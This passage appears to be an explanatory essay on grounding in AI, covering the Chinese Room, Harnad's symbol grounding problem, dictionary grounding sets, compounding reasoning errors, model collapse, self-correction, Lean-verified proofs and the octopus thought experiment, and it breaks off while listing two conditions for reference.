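# Grounding AI abstractions through simulation, embodied feedback and dialogue with people

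## What does it mean to ground an AI's abstractions?

In artificial intelligence, grounding is a connection between a system's symbols or internal states and the things they are about. An abstraction, such as "friction", "fairness" or "supply", is a concept or rule that leaves out detail to cover many cases. People usually have some experience related to such concepts before they learn them. They have slipped on ice, quarrelled over the last slice of cake or found a shop shelf empty. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and often trained further on images, human feedback or tasks. It can combine the same words into new ideas, such as a theory of friction, without having had those experiences.

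One worry is that an AI's words mean nothing to the system that produces them. Another is that the words mean what they should, but nothing corrects the system when it combines them badly. Philosophers raised the first worry decades before language models existed, and most of the vocabulary used to discuss it comes from them.

### Symbols defined by symbols

Much early AI research rested on the physical symbol system hypothesis, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon put forward in 1976. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), a philosophical paper on language models, counts it among the most influential statements of that tradition. On this view, intelligence consists of processes that operate on structures of symbols, and a program handles each symbol purely by its shape. Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote such programs to answer questions about short stories. Given a story in which a man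 receives a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying, the program could reply that he did not eat it, though the story doesn't say whether he did. Some researchers concluded that such programs literally understood what they read.

John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) uses a thought experiment, now known as the Chinese Room, to argue that running a program cannot by itself amount to understanding. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for matching characters by shape. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to pass back answers, without knowing that they are questions and answers. With good enough rules, his answers look exactly like a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so running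 the program cannot give it an understanding of Chinese either. To the reply that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands, Searle answers that he could memorise the rules, do everything in his head, and still not understand Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* separates the narrow conclusion that running a program is not enough for understanding, which is the only one that matters for grounding, from Searle's broader conclusion that human minds are not computational systems at all.

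Ten years later, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad recast the difficulty as a question about symbols in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). The problem is how symbols can mean something to the system that uses them when only other symbols define them. Harnad gives the example of learning Chinese as a second language from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each string of characters you look up leads to more strings, which he calls a merry-go-round. A codebreaker might just manage to learn the language this way by drawing on a first language and experience of the world. Harnad thinks it would be impossible to learn a *first* language this way, and that any purely symbolic program is in this position. Without an answer to the symbol grounding problem, any meaning in the program's output is, in his phrase, "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

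Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that Harnad's question is narrower than Searle's. Searle doubted that any program could understand, whereas Harnad set understanding aside, criticized only symbolic AI, and thought the problem could be solved.

That solution works from the bottom up. When light from a horse reaches the eye, the system forms what Harnad calls an iconic representation, an internal analogue of the shape the horse projects onto the retina. The system can compare icons to judge how alike two animals look, but it can't name animals from icons alone, because there are endlessly many icons and they blend into one another. So it must also learn a categorical representation, which detects only the features that reliably distinguish horses from things that could be mistaken for them. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn to detect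 these features from examples paired with feedback about their names. The symbol "horse" then names a category the system can identify for itself, so the regress of definitions can stop there.

### How an abstraction inherits grounding

Nobody could learn every word this way, and Harnad's scheme does not require it. A learner who can recognise horses and stripes but has never seen a zebra can be told that "zebra" means "horse" and "stripes". The learner then has only a description of zebras, with no separate detector for them, but could in principle identify a zebra on first seeing one. "Zebra" inherits its grounding from "horse" and "stripes". This definition is rough, since a horse in a striped blanket would also fit it. "Zebra" can then help define a term more remote from perception. Definitions can keep building on one another in this way, so a concept that nobody could point to may still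 rest on things that somebody once saw.

A toy dictionary in *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) shows how to work out how many words must be learned directly. It defines "apple" as "red fruit", "red" as "dark color", "color" as "dark or light", "fruit" as "eatable thing" and "eatable" as "good". Some definitions are circular. "Good" is "not bad" and "bad" is "not good", "dark" and "light" are defined as each other's opposites, and "not", "or" and "thing" are each defined only as themselves. A reader must already know "good" or "bad" to work out "eatable" and then "fruit". Someone who knows "good", "dark", "not", "or" and "thing" can work out "light", then "color", then "red", and can reach "apple" through "eatable" and "fruit".

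The general version treats a dictionary as a graph, with an arrow from word *u* to word *v* whenever *u* appears in the definition of *v*. A word is definable from a set *U* if every word in its definition is either in *U* or definable from *U*. *U* is a grounding set if every word in the dictionary is either in *U* or definable from it. Equivalently, every circle of definitions must contain at least one word from *U*, because otherwise each word in the circle would depend on another being defined first.

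Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé, Harnad and colleagues (2014) applied this to four English dictionaries in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*. They repeatedly removed every word that no remaining definition used, until there were no more such words. The words that remained, called the Kernel, made up about a tenth of the dictionary and could define all the rest. They then searched inside the Kernel for the smallest grounding set. That search is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard), but they found exact answers for the two small dictionaries and near-optimal answers for the two large ones.

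| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest grounding set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

So a learner who already knew between 1 and 2 per cent of the words could, in principle, learn the rest by reading. The figure depends on heavy simplification. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues kept only the first meaning of each word, ignored grammar and word order, and left out function words such as "if" and "not", so they assume the learner already knows how to read a definition. They also stress that knowing this small set of words may not be enough in practice.

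Which words make up the small set matters as much as how many there are. *Hierarchies in Dictionary Definition Space* (2009) found that Kernel words are more concrete than the rest and that people learn them younger, but once the researchers removed the effect of age, the Kernel words were more abstract. In the 2014 study, at least half of each smallest set came from the Kernel's densely interlinked Core, whose words are common and learned early but less concrete than those around it. The Core words in the smallest sets were even less concrete than Core words picked at random. This is a little awkward for Harnad's picture, because pointing can teach "horse" but is a much clumsier way to teach a good part of the starting words.

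### From words to vectors

A language model represents text as numbers rather than dictionary entries. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words such as "-ing", or punctuation marks. It assigns each token a vector, a long list of numbers that can be pictured as a position in a space with very many dimensions. The network then changes each vector based on the tokens around it, so that "bank" near "river" ends up with different numbers from "bank" near "loan", and computes a probability for every token that might come next. During training, an algorithm compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the network's internal numbers to make that token slightly more probable in that context. After many adjustments, tokens that occur in similar contexts have vectors that lie close together. The distances between vectors thus apply an idea linguists proposed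 in the 1950s, that the contexts in which a word appears reveal much of its meaning.

Patterns of human use shape these vectors, so they are not arbitrary in the way the symbols of early AI were. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that Harnad's question still arises when numbers replace symbols, and they call it the vector grounding problem. Harnad recommended using a neural network to link names to sensory input. A language model is a neural network, but one trained on text receives only more names, and Harnad still holds that words cannot supply that first, direct link.

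### Five things called grounding

Part of the difficulty in this literature is that "grounding" has several meanings, and writers slide between them. Coelho Mollo and Millière separate five.

Referential grounding connects a representation to the particular thing or property in the world that it stands for. The word "Paris" is grounded this way, and arguably a map of Paris is too. Sensorimotor grounding connects a concept to perceptions and movements within the same system, as when "football" is linked to the feel of a kick and the sight of a pitch. Relational grounding connects words to other words, as when someone learns that bachelors are unmarried males. In communicative grounding, people try to make sure they mean the same thing, so that the meaning becomes part of their common ground. For example, a helper asked for "the blue coat" checks which coat before fetching it. Epistemic grounding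 links words to a store of information. MYCIN, a 1970s program for diagnosing blood infections, had this kind of grounding because it answered by searching a collection of medical facts and rules.

Harnad proposes a sensorimotor solution, but Coelho Mollo and Millière think it is incomplete. Linking the word "horse" to an internal image of a horse links one representation to another, which leaves unexplained what makes the image an image *of horses*. Harnad's paper offers a partial answer: the link from horse to retina to detector is causal, and if the system can discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to, that ability fixes what the symbols mean. Whether causation and competence are enough is still disputed. There is more agreement that the referential sense of grounding is the one at issue. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, accepts that it is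 the only one of the five senses that connects to the world, but holds that nobody has yet solved the problem.

Engineers mostly use the word in a more modest sense. Chandu, Bisk and Black (2021), in *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP*, surveyed language technology papers from 1980 to 2020 and found the term applied to any linking of text to data, images or sound. In what they call static grounding, a user asks for the weather, the program queries a database and reports the result, and everyone assumes the database is correct. In dynamic grounding, the program and the user first settle what the user wants through questions and confirmations. *Grounding from an AI and Cognitive Science Lens* (2024) reported that the field still had no consistent definition. This matters in practice because a chatbot can be "grounded" in a weather database and still repeat a false reading from a broken thermometer.

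### From text to the social world

*Experience Grounds Language* (Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues, 2020) gives one of the fullest statements of the proposal that AI systems should learn from the world beyond text. It sorts language learning into five stages, called World Scopes, according to what the learner learns from: a small curated body of text, the text of the internet, perception, embodiment (acting in an environment), and social life. The paper placed most research at the time in the internet stage.

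To show what each stage adds, they ask whether an orange is more like a baseball or more like a banana. A learner with a small corpus can tell that all three are nouns. Internet text may add that oranges and baseballs roll. Video gives some idea of how far each one deforms, but not how much force that takes. A learner who has handled them knows that the orange and the baseball can be gripped and thrown in similar ways, while the orange and the banana both have peel and can be eaten. To illustrate the step from watching to acting, they ask whether a ceramic or a paper plate would make the better frisbee. An observer who has never thrown anything can't test this by throwing the plates.

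Each stage has a test. A learner has not reached the perception stage if it can succeed without perceiving, and has not reached the social stage unless its goals require cooperation with a person. The test for embodiment is the strictest, since it excludes any learner whose possible actions and their consequences someone could list in full. Bisk and colleagues note that even complex simulations tend to allow such a list. By their own standard, then, a simulated house can help train a learner for embodiment but does not provide it.

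The paper's view that text training was near the point of diminishing returns has dated. By 2023, language models performed at or above human level on many linguistic tasks, according to Coelho Mollo and Millière. A model may well get the frisbee question right, since people have written plenty about plates and frisbees. The point about trying things out still holds, and it matters most for ideas that nobody has written about yet.

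### Reference and correction

Bisk and colleagues argue that models built from text alone work with patterns "void of meaning" and cannot test a new hypothesis by acting on it. These are separate problems, and solving either one could leave the other unsolved.

Someone who believes that Paris lies on the Rhine has a false belief about Paris, and the belief could not be false if it were about nothing. In a 2026 summary of their argument, Coelho Mollo and Millière list the ability to explain such errors among the requirements for any good theory of reference. They claim only that language models can refer, and do not credit them with any conception of truth or falsity. Inherited grounding, in which a word gets its meaning from other grounded words, has the same limit. "Unicorn" is built from "horse" and "horn", which are as well grounded as the parts of "zebra", but someone has to look at the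 world to find out that zebras exist and unicorns don't.

A system's behavior can also be corrected when it is unclear whether its symbols refer to anything. One reply to the Chinese Room was to put the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle answered that the man in the room could do this job too. Some of the characters he receives would now come from the camera, and some he sends out would drive the motors, but he would understand no more than before. If Searle's argument works, it shows that the robot means nothing by "wall". But walking into a wall would still change which characters come in, and a rulebook that allows for learning could then change what the robot does next, so it need not keep hitting the wall.

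The wall gives the robot external feedback, which is information from outside the system about whether an idea is right. Simulation, physical action and conversation with people can all supply it. Even though philosophers disagree about meaning, and no experiment settles what "wall" means to a robot, an experimenter can test the feedback's value as correction by removing or falsifying it and seeing whether the system's conclusions change.

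Feedback corrects an idea only if the system connects the result with the right part of its reasoning. A robot that drops a cup learns that something was wrong, but the fault could be in its estimate of the cup's weight, its grip, or its concept of friction. If none of its internal states tracks friction specifically, dropping a hundred cups may improve how it handles cups without changing its concept of friction.

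## Why can reasoning that stays within symbols drift from reality?

A robot that drops a cup can detect that something went wrong, but a language model that reasons only from text may not detect its errors. Its conclusions can drift, meaning that the mismatch between its reasoning and the facts grows as the reasoning goes on. The same can happen to a model trained on its own output. Su (2026), in *Human Simulation Computation*, attributes the problem to training on fixed text, which leaves a model relying on "linguistic consistency rather than grounded feedback". Su supports this with theoretical argument and proposes a system that thinks, acts and learns from the results in a loop. The explanation is plausible, but it covers several different faults, and fixing one may not fix the others.

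### Small errors multiply

Suppose a model works through a problem in 50 steps and gets each step right 98 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that every step is right is 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent. For 100 steps it is about 13 per cent. To get all 50 steps right nine times in ten, the model would need to be about 99.8 per cent accurate at each step.

Real errors are rarely independent. A model that misreads a unit in step 3 may get the next ten steps wrong for the same reason. Errors then cluster in a few chains, and more of the other chains are free of errors. With the same average accuracy per step, 98 per cent of chains would be perfect if all the errors fell in the other 2 per cent, but none would be if every chain contained exactly one error. The correct figure to multiply is the accuracy of each step given that every earlier step was right. If that figure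 is 98 per cent throughout, the chance that a 50-step chain is perfect is 36 per cent, however the later errors depend on the earlier ones.

A wrong step doesn't always ruin the answer, because two errors can cancel out or the model can go back and correct itself. Long chains are dangerous mainly when nothing checks them along the way. With an error rate of 2 per cent per step, a 50-step chain has a 36 per cent chance of being perfect. If a check after each step catches nine errors in ten, never rejects a correct step, and makes the model try again, the error rate falls to about 0.2 per cent and the chance of a perfect chain rises to about 90 per cent.

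### Rules without their conditions

An abstraction often leaves out the conditions under which it holds. Checking steps one at a time helps less when each step follows a sound rule and the fault is in how the rules combine.

Suppose someone asks a model for a cheap fridge thermometer, and it suggests a narrow tube of coloured water. Liquids expand as they warm, so the water level should show the temperature, and water stays liquid in a fridge, which is kept a few degrees above 0°C. But the rule about expansion fails in part of the fridge's range, because water shrinks as it warms from 0°C to about 4°C, where it is densest. The level falls as the fridge warms from 1 to 3°C, then climbs back at higher temperatures, so the same mark can mean that the milk is about to freeze or that it is too warm to keep.

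This can't be inferred from the words "liquid", "water" and "expand" alone. As with the frisbee question, a current model may well catch the mistake because physics books mention water's odd behavior, but books can't help it with an exception that nobody has written down. Someone who knew no physics would discover the fault by leaving the tube next to a working thermometer for an afternoon.

### Several accounts can fit the same text

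Checking whether conclusions agree with everything else the model has read rules out many of them, but it cannot determine which are true, because incompatible accounts can fit the same text equally well.

An umbrella seller's ledger might show the most sales on the days with the highest prices. Perhaps customers take a high price as a sign of quality, so raising it increases sales. Or perhaps the seller raises the price when it rains, which is also when people need umbrellas. The ledger doesn't record the weather, so both explanations fit the data, and a model could write a persuasive essay for either. Only the first implies that doubling the price on a sunny day would increase sales. The seller could probably find out which is right by charging more on a few sunny days, but not by collecting more of the same records.

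Language models learn from many texts, including many reports of real experiments. Agreement with a large record of such experiments is much stronger evidence than agreement with a story. But reasoning from text can still drift from reality when the record contains no observation that distinguishes between competing explanations, as is usually the case for a new hypothesis.

### AI-written ideas put to the test

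People who judge an idea from its description face a similar difficulty. In an earlier study, experts rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. Such ideas also tend to be less feasible or less well-grounded, according to early work summarized in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026). *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) examined what happened when people carried out the ideas.

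They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea within topics the researcher had chosen. Nineteen received an idea from a human expert and 24 received one from a system built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the ideas concerned new ways of prompting language models, and the researchers did not know where theirs came from. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. On average, they spent 103 hours writing code, running the experiments and writing a short paper on the results. Another 58 experts, who also did not know the source of the ideas, reviewed the projects. The table gives average scores out of 10, with the "before" scores taken from the earlier study.

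| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI-written ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before execution, but their scores fell by between one and two points on each after it. The human ideas' scores held steady except for the overall score, which fell by 0.6. The AI ideas' larger drop was statistically significant on all four measures. The evidence that the human ideas ended up ahead is weaker. When Si and colleagues averaged the reviews for each project, the human ideas' lead after execution was not significant on any measure. It was significant on most measures when they counted all 181 reviews separately, but reviews of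 the same project are not really independent evidence.

Changes made during execution explain little of the gap. The researchers altered about three details per project in both groups. In six AI projects they used automatic scoring instead of a planned study with human raters, to save time and money, but excluding those six did not change the result. The reviewers' focus changed more than the projects did. Before execution they had often assumed that a method would work, and one found an idea exciting "if the experiments show significant improvements". Afterwards they could see whether the results had improved. They also noticed missing comparisons and high computing requirements that hardly anyone had raised when reading the proposals.

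The human ideas may have held up better because the people who proposed them had run similar experiments before and discarded ideas they expected to fail, though the study did not test this. The study was also small, covered one narrow kind of research, and used a model that current ones have long overtaken. Because the model never saw the results, the study measures what is lost by judging ideas without feedback, but not how much the model could have improved them with it.

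### Models trained on their own output

Drift can also build up across generations of models when each one learns from text that the previous one wrote. The simplest version uses a Gaussian, or bell curve, which is defined by its mean and its variance, a measure of how widely values spread. Each generation fits a new curve to 100 samples drawn from the previous curve, discarding the older samples.

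The standard maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. That mean is at the centre of the samples, so they lie slightly closer to it than to the true mean, and the estimate is slightly too small on average. With *n* samples, each round multiplies the expected variance by (*n* − 1)/*n*. Turgeman and Tirer (2026) recover this standard result as a special case of their own in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*. For 100 samples the factor is 0.99, so after 100 rounds the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, of its starting value.

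Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* removes this bias, but it doesn't stop the loss. The expected variance stays constant only because the variance grows a lot in a few runs while shrinking in most. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. The mean also drifts, because each round starts from the previous round's mean. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) found in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the spread vanishes in roughly as many rounds as there are samples per round, so larger datasets slow the process in proportion.

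Words disappear in a similar way. If a word happens to be missing from one round's sample, the next model gives it a probability of zero, and no later round can bring it back. Suresh and colleagues showed that a word with *m* occurrences in the original text survives *k* rounds with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−*m*/*k*). A word with 1,000 occurrences therefore has at least a 63 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 rounds, while a word with ten occurrences is guaranteed that chance for only ten rounds.

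Shumailov and colleagues call the wider phenomenon model collapse. In its early stage a model loses rare cases, and in its late stage its output bears little resemblance to the original data. They attribute it to chance in sampling, models too simple to represent the data, and training methods that fit the data imperfectly. They tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, which they first trained on real Wikipedia text. The model then generated a 64-token continuation of each 64-token passage, and the next generation was trained on these continuations. Later generations trained without any real text became worse at predicting it. When each generation also trained on a random tenth of the original data, performance declined only slightly.

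The samples degraded visibly over successive generations. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued, somewhat shakily, with Perpendicular Revival architecture. The fifth generation produced a list of languages, and the ninth described jackrabbits with black, white, blue and red tails. Penalising repetition produced even worse models.

These runs discarded most or all of the real data at each generation, which developers have no reason to do in practice. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that errors stay bounded when synthetic data accumulates alongside real data instead of replacing it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argued more broadly in *Position* that researchers and the press had overstated the danger. They found eight definitions of collapse across 28 papers, which explbain some of the disagreement. In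 one experiment, an image model's error doubled within five generations and then levelled off, which one team counted as collapse and another as evidence that accumulating data prevents it. Schaeffer and colleagues expect models in practice to lose rare cases but not to decline catastrophically. They cannot say how many cases models will lose or how fast.

In the Gaussian example, if the 100 original samples stay in the pool and every later batch joins them, the expected variance never falls below 98 per cent of the true value by Turgeman and Tirer's bound, even if every new sample is synthetic. When each new batch replaced the last, it fell to 37 per cent after 100 rounds. For the estimates to converge on the truth, however, the pool also needs fresh real samples. They converge if and only if a certain sum over all rounds grows without limit. Each round adds to this sum the real share of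 its new batch multiplied by that batch's share of the whole pool. Any fixed share of real data in each batch is enough, however small, but the estimate of the mean can converge very slowly once more than half of each batch is synthetic.

Experiments with language models since then have had mixed results. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models on different blends of web text and synthetic text, for one generation only. With large amounts of data, models trained on a blend containing one-third rephrased web pages reached the same performance five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Textbook-style material, which a model wrote from keywords in web pages, did clearly worse on its own, and a blend containing two-thirds of it also did worse than plain web text. One possible reason is that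 a rephrased page still contains what its human author observed, while a textbook built from keywords contains mostly what the generating model had already learned.

Over more generations, the losses can be slow and easy to miss. *SIGMA* (2026) restarted training from the same base model 50 times, each time mixing real text into the previous generation's output, and still measured a mild but steady narrowing. *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) found that ordinary test scores can hold steady at first while the variety in a model's predictions shrinks. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop additional data from improving a model. A model could stall in this way without getting worse from one generation to the next.

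Another remedy, besides adding more human text, is to keep only the synthetic examples that pass a check. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) reviews evidence suggesting that the selected examples can substantially outperform unfiltered synthetic data and, in some settings, even the full human-written dataset. But the checker may be flawed too. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) finds that the benefit of using a biased checker depends partly on how large its bias is and how strictly it filters.

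### Can a model correct itself?

A trained model can also revise its own text without further training. The mathematics of collapse does not apply here. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) studied models that repeatedly rewrite text and found nothing that rules out an increase in variety. Accuracy is a separate question, and researchers have disagreed about whether revision brings the text closer to the facts. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) cites both *Large language models cannot self-correct reasoning yet*, a 2023 paper by Jie Huang and colleagues, and *Large language models have intrinsic self-correction ability* in the same list.

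Later results don't fully support either title. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) compared methods that use only the model with methods that draw on outside resources. Both brought significant gains, particularly on multi-step reasoning problems, but the gains from outside resources were more stable. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reports that improvement from self-revision commonly stops within a few rounds, and that models often fail to fix an error even when shown where it is. Flawed reflection can also strengthen a mistaken belief.

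The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers can train a model to revise its own work without outside feedback when it is in use. But the feedback may have come earlier, during training. In STaR, a training method that *What Am I Missing?* (2026) describes, models refine their reasoning with hints derived from correct answers, which somebody had to supply.

Whether a model can catch its own mistake probably depends largely on whether checking the text produces a contradiction. A model that has written 17 × 24 = 418 can multiply again, get 408 and see the conflict. One that has solved an equation can substitute the solution and check that both sides match. Rereading the design for the water thermometer reveals no such conflict unless the model also recalls the fact it overlooked.

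Sampling many answers and taking the most common one has the same limit, because voting removes scattered errors but amplifies errors that most attempts share. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each independent attempt is right 60 per cent of the time. A majority vote over 101 attempts is then right about 98 per cent of the time. If a bias towards a misconception makes each attempt right only 40 per cent of the time, the vote is right about 2 per cent of the time.

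Some of what researchers call self-correction also relies on other software. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), a model translates problems into logic programs, and a separate solver works out what follows from them. An automated loop lets the model try to repair programs that go wrong, and the paper identifies this loop as the main source of the method's performance.

### When symbols are enough

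Mathematics offers the strongest case against the idea that reasoning needs contact with the physical world. Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and from what Lean has already accepted. An AI system that proposes bad steps will lose time, but those steps won't get into the finished proof.

In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For a two-by-two grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger grids, too, the formulas differ only in their signs. The determinant can be computed quickly, but the proofs establish that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster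 than any polynomial in the size of the grid. The exception is arithmetic in which plus and minus are the same, where the permanent equals the determinant. Both proofs come with Lean versions, and the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) remarks in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that these certify the proofs well beyond what a journal would normally demand.

Anthropic's Lean version is 73,000 lines long. If each line were an independent step with a 99.99 per cent chance of being right, a proof that long would be free of errors less than once in a thousand attempts. So a long chain of reasoning can avoid drifting even without contact with physical things, provided that something catches the errors.

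Lean checks whether a conclusion follows, but 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news report on the two proofs, points out that Lean cannot check whether the formal theorem is the one its authors meant. They might have left out an assumption or changed a definition. In Lean's main mathematical library, for instance, dividing by zero gives zero, so a carelessly written statement can be provable without meaning what its author intended. A person who understands the original question has to compare it with the formal theorem.

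Outside mathematics the gap is wider, because the premises can be false. If Lean is given the premises that every liquid expands as it warms and that water at 2°C is a liquid, it will accept a proof that water at 2°C expands as it warms. Every step is valid, but water at that temperature contracts as it warms, so a water thermometer designed on this reasoning wouldn't work in a fridge. Checking the logic can't correct the false premise. A simulator might expose the error if its developers included this behavior, and so might a person who had once tried to build such a thermometer. Testing the thermometer in a fridge would expose it without anyone having to know the answer beforehand.

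## Can a model trained on text refer to the world?

A person who writes that water at 2°C expands as it warms is wrong about water. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a language model trained only on text refers to water at all when it writes the same sentence.

### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. They define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, such as the things that words pick out or what a speaker intends to communicate. Their reason is that text contains only form, and a system can't learn a relation between two things from just one of them, however much text it is trained on.

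Bender and Koller's thought experiment has two people, A and B, stranded on separate islands and chatting by telegraph. A hyper-intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place, which works well for small talk. Then a bear attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks and begs for advice. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would give itself away here, because it has never connected the word "stick" with sticks. They expected it to fail in the same way if A asked how to build a coconut catapult.

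Sahlgren and Carlsson replied in 2021 that very few people could give useful advice about bears, yet nobody concludes that the others don't understand English. Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, adds two more islanders who are experts at fighting off bears with sticks and talk only about that. After listening to them for long enough, the octopus could tell A what to do, even though it had never encountered a bear or a stick. It couldn't help before because it hadn't heard conversations on the right subject, and more text was enough to fix that.

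Language models have since given plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore retell the story so that the islanders may never notice the switch. Without the failed prediction, all that remains is the intuition that the octopus's messages mean nothing in themselves. Gubelmann distinguishes this worry from an engineering problem by asking whether it would disappear if theorists changed how they think about it. An octopus that can't help with bears would still be useless to A, but theorists would no longer worry that its excellent advice is meaningless.

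The argument's weak point is the step from "text contains only form" to "text reveals nothing about the other side of the relation". Text can reveal something about the world because words vary with the things they describe. People tend to tell events in the order they happened, as in "I came, I saw, I conquered", and they mention things together that occur together. You could probably work out when a stranger's family had a baby from a stack of their shopping receipts, but only because you already know what a baby is.

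### Harnad's two Turing tests

That last point matters most to Stevan Harnad, whose dictionary argument started the debate. He sets out his current position in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, where he distinguishes two versions of Alan Turing's test of whether people can tell a machine from a person. T2 covers only what the machine can do with words. T3 requires a robot that also perceives and handles the things it talks about as well as a normal person does. Language models are T2 systems, and Harnad thinks that grounding requires T3.

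The reasoning builds on his older account, in which a definition can ground a new word only if the words in the definition are already grounded. To ground its first words, a system must be able to recognise the things they name and, in the newer account, also do the right thing with them, which it learns by trial, error and correction. A model trained on text has no such words to start from, so none of its words is grounded.

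People blind from birth know a great deal about color from what others tell them, which looks like a counterexample. Harnad argues in *Vector Grounding?* (2023) that they understand what they hear by building on words grounded in their own other senses. The same is true of Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf from early childhood.

Oddly, this means a teacher's words needn't be grounded for the teacher. Someone who knows horses and stripes could learn what "zebra" means from a chatbot, just as from a dictionary, even if no word means anything to the chatbot. On this view, models pass verbal tests by cheating with what Harnad calls "a superhuman database of crib notes". In *Language writ large*, Harnad (2025) says nobody understands how ChatGPT does what it does, but suggests that regularities inherent in language help when a model learns from enough of it.

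The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is about whether the system itself must have handled something. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and couldn't recognise it, but they can still talk about it. Harnad can explain this by tracing their definitions back to things they have handled. A model's words also trace back to things people have handled, but the model hasn't handled any of them itself. He thinks this leaves the words meaningful to us but not to the model. If "meaningful to" implies understanding, his opponents Coelho Mollo and Millière need not disagree, since they claim only that models refer. In 2023, Harnad read their abstract line by line, skimmed the rest and decided, partly correctly, that they were discussing something other than what he had meant by symbol grounding.

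### A route around the problem

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025) describes how a model can be useful even when all contact with the world happens outside the model. The paper uses category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects through the mappings between them.

Suppose a woman wants to know when the Sunday ferry leaves. On the human route, she looks up the timetable and interprets it as a set of claims about the world. On the artificial route, she types a prompt, software turns it into tokens, a trained model produces an output, and she interprets that output as a set of claims. She could also walk to the quay and watch. The diagram shows this kind of experience as an arrow directly from people to the world, and the artificial route doesn't use that arrow.

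Let *H* be the set of claims that an ideally well-informed person in a user's situation could draw from reliable sources, and *M* the set that the user draws from the model's output. The model is sound in that situation if *M* ⊆ *H*, meaning the sources support every claim the user draws from the output. A claim in *M* but not in *H* is a hallucination.

This definition separates hallucinations from falsehoods. If the timetable is out of date and the model repeats it, the answer is false but isn't a hallucination. If the model makes up a departure at 9:40 and the captain happens to have moved the sailing to 9:40 that morning, the answer is true but is still a hallucination. Vague prompts also limit which claims are safe. If ferries leave for two islands on Sundays and the prompt names neither, only claims that hold for both are safe, or formally those in the intersection of the two sets *H*.

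Floridi and colleagues conclude that language models circumvent the symbol grounding problem rather than solve it, by drawing on content that people have already connected to the world. They regard hallucination as intrinsic to this arrangement rather than a bug. Harnad agrees that the models are ungrounded but thinks this account of experience is too weak, because grounding requires the ability to do things with a ferry, for example, and not just to see it leave.

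The framework is better at describing errors than at ruling out reference. It deliberately leaves out what happens inside people and models, and on the artificial route only the user's interpretation assigns a meaning. The diagram therefore could not show a meaning inside the model even if one existed. Finding out whether one exists requires considering what training does to the model's internal states.

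### Two conditions for reference

Coelho Mollo and Millière do this with the help of teleosemantics, a family of theories on which what a state represents depends partly on its function. They hold that a system's internal states refer to things in the world when they meet two conditions:

1. The states stand in appropriate causal-informational relations to the world.
2. The states have a history of selection that has given them the function of carrying this information.

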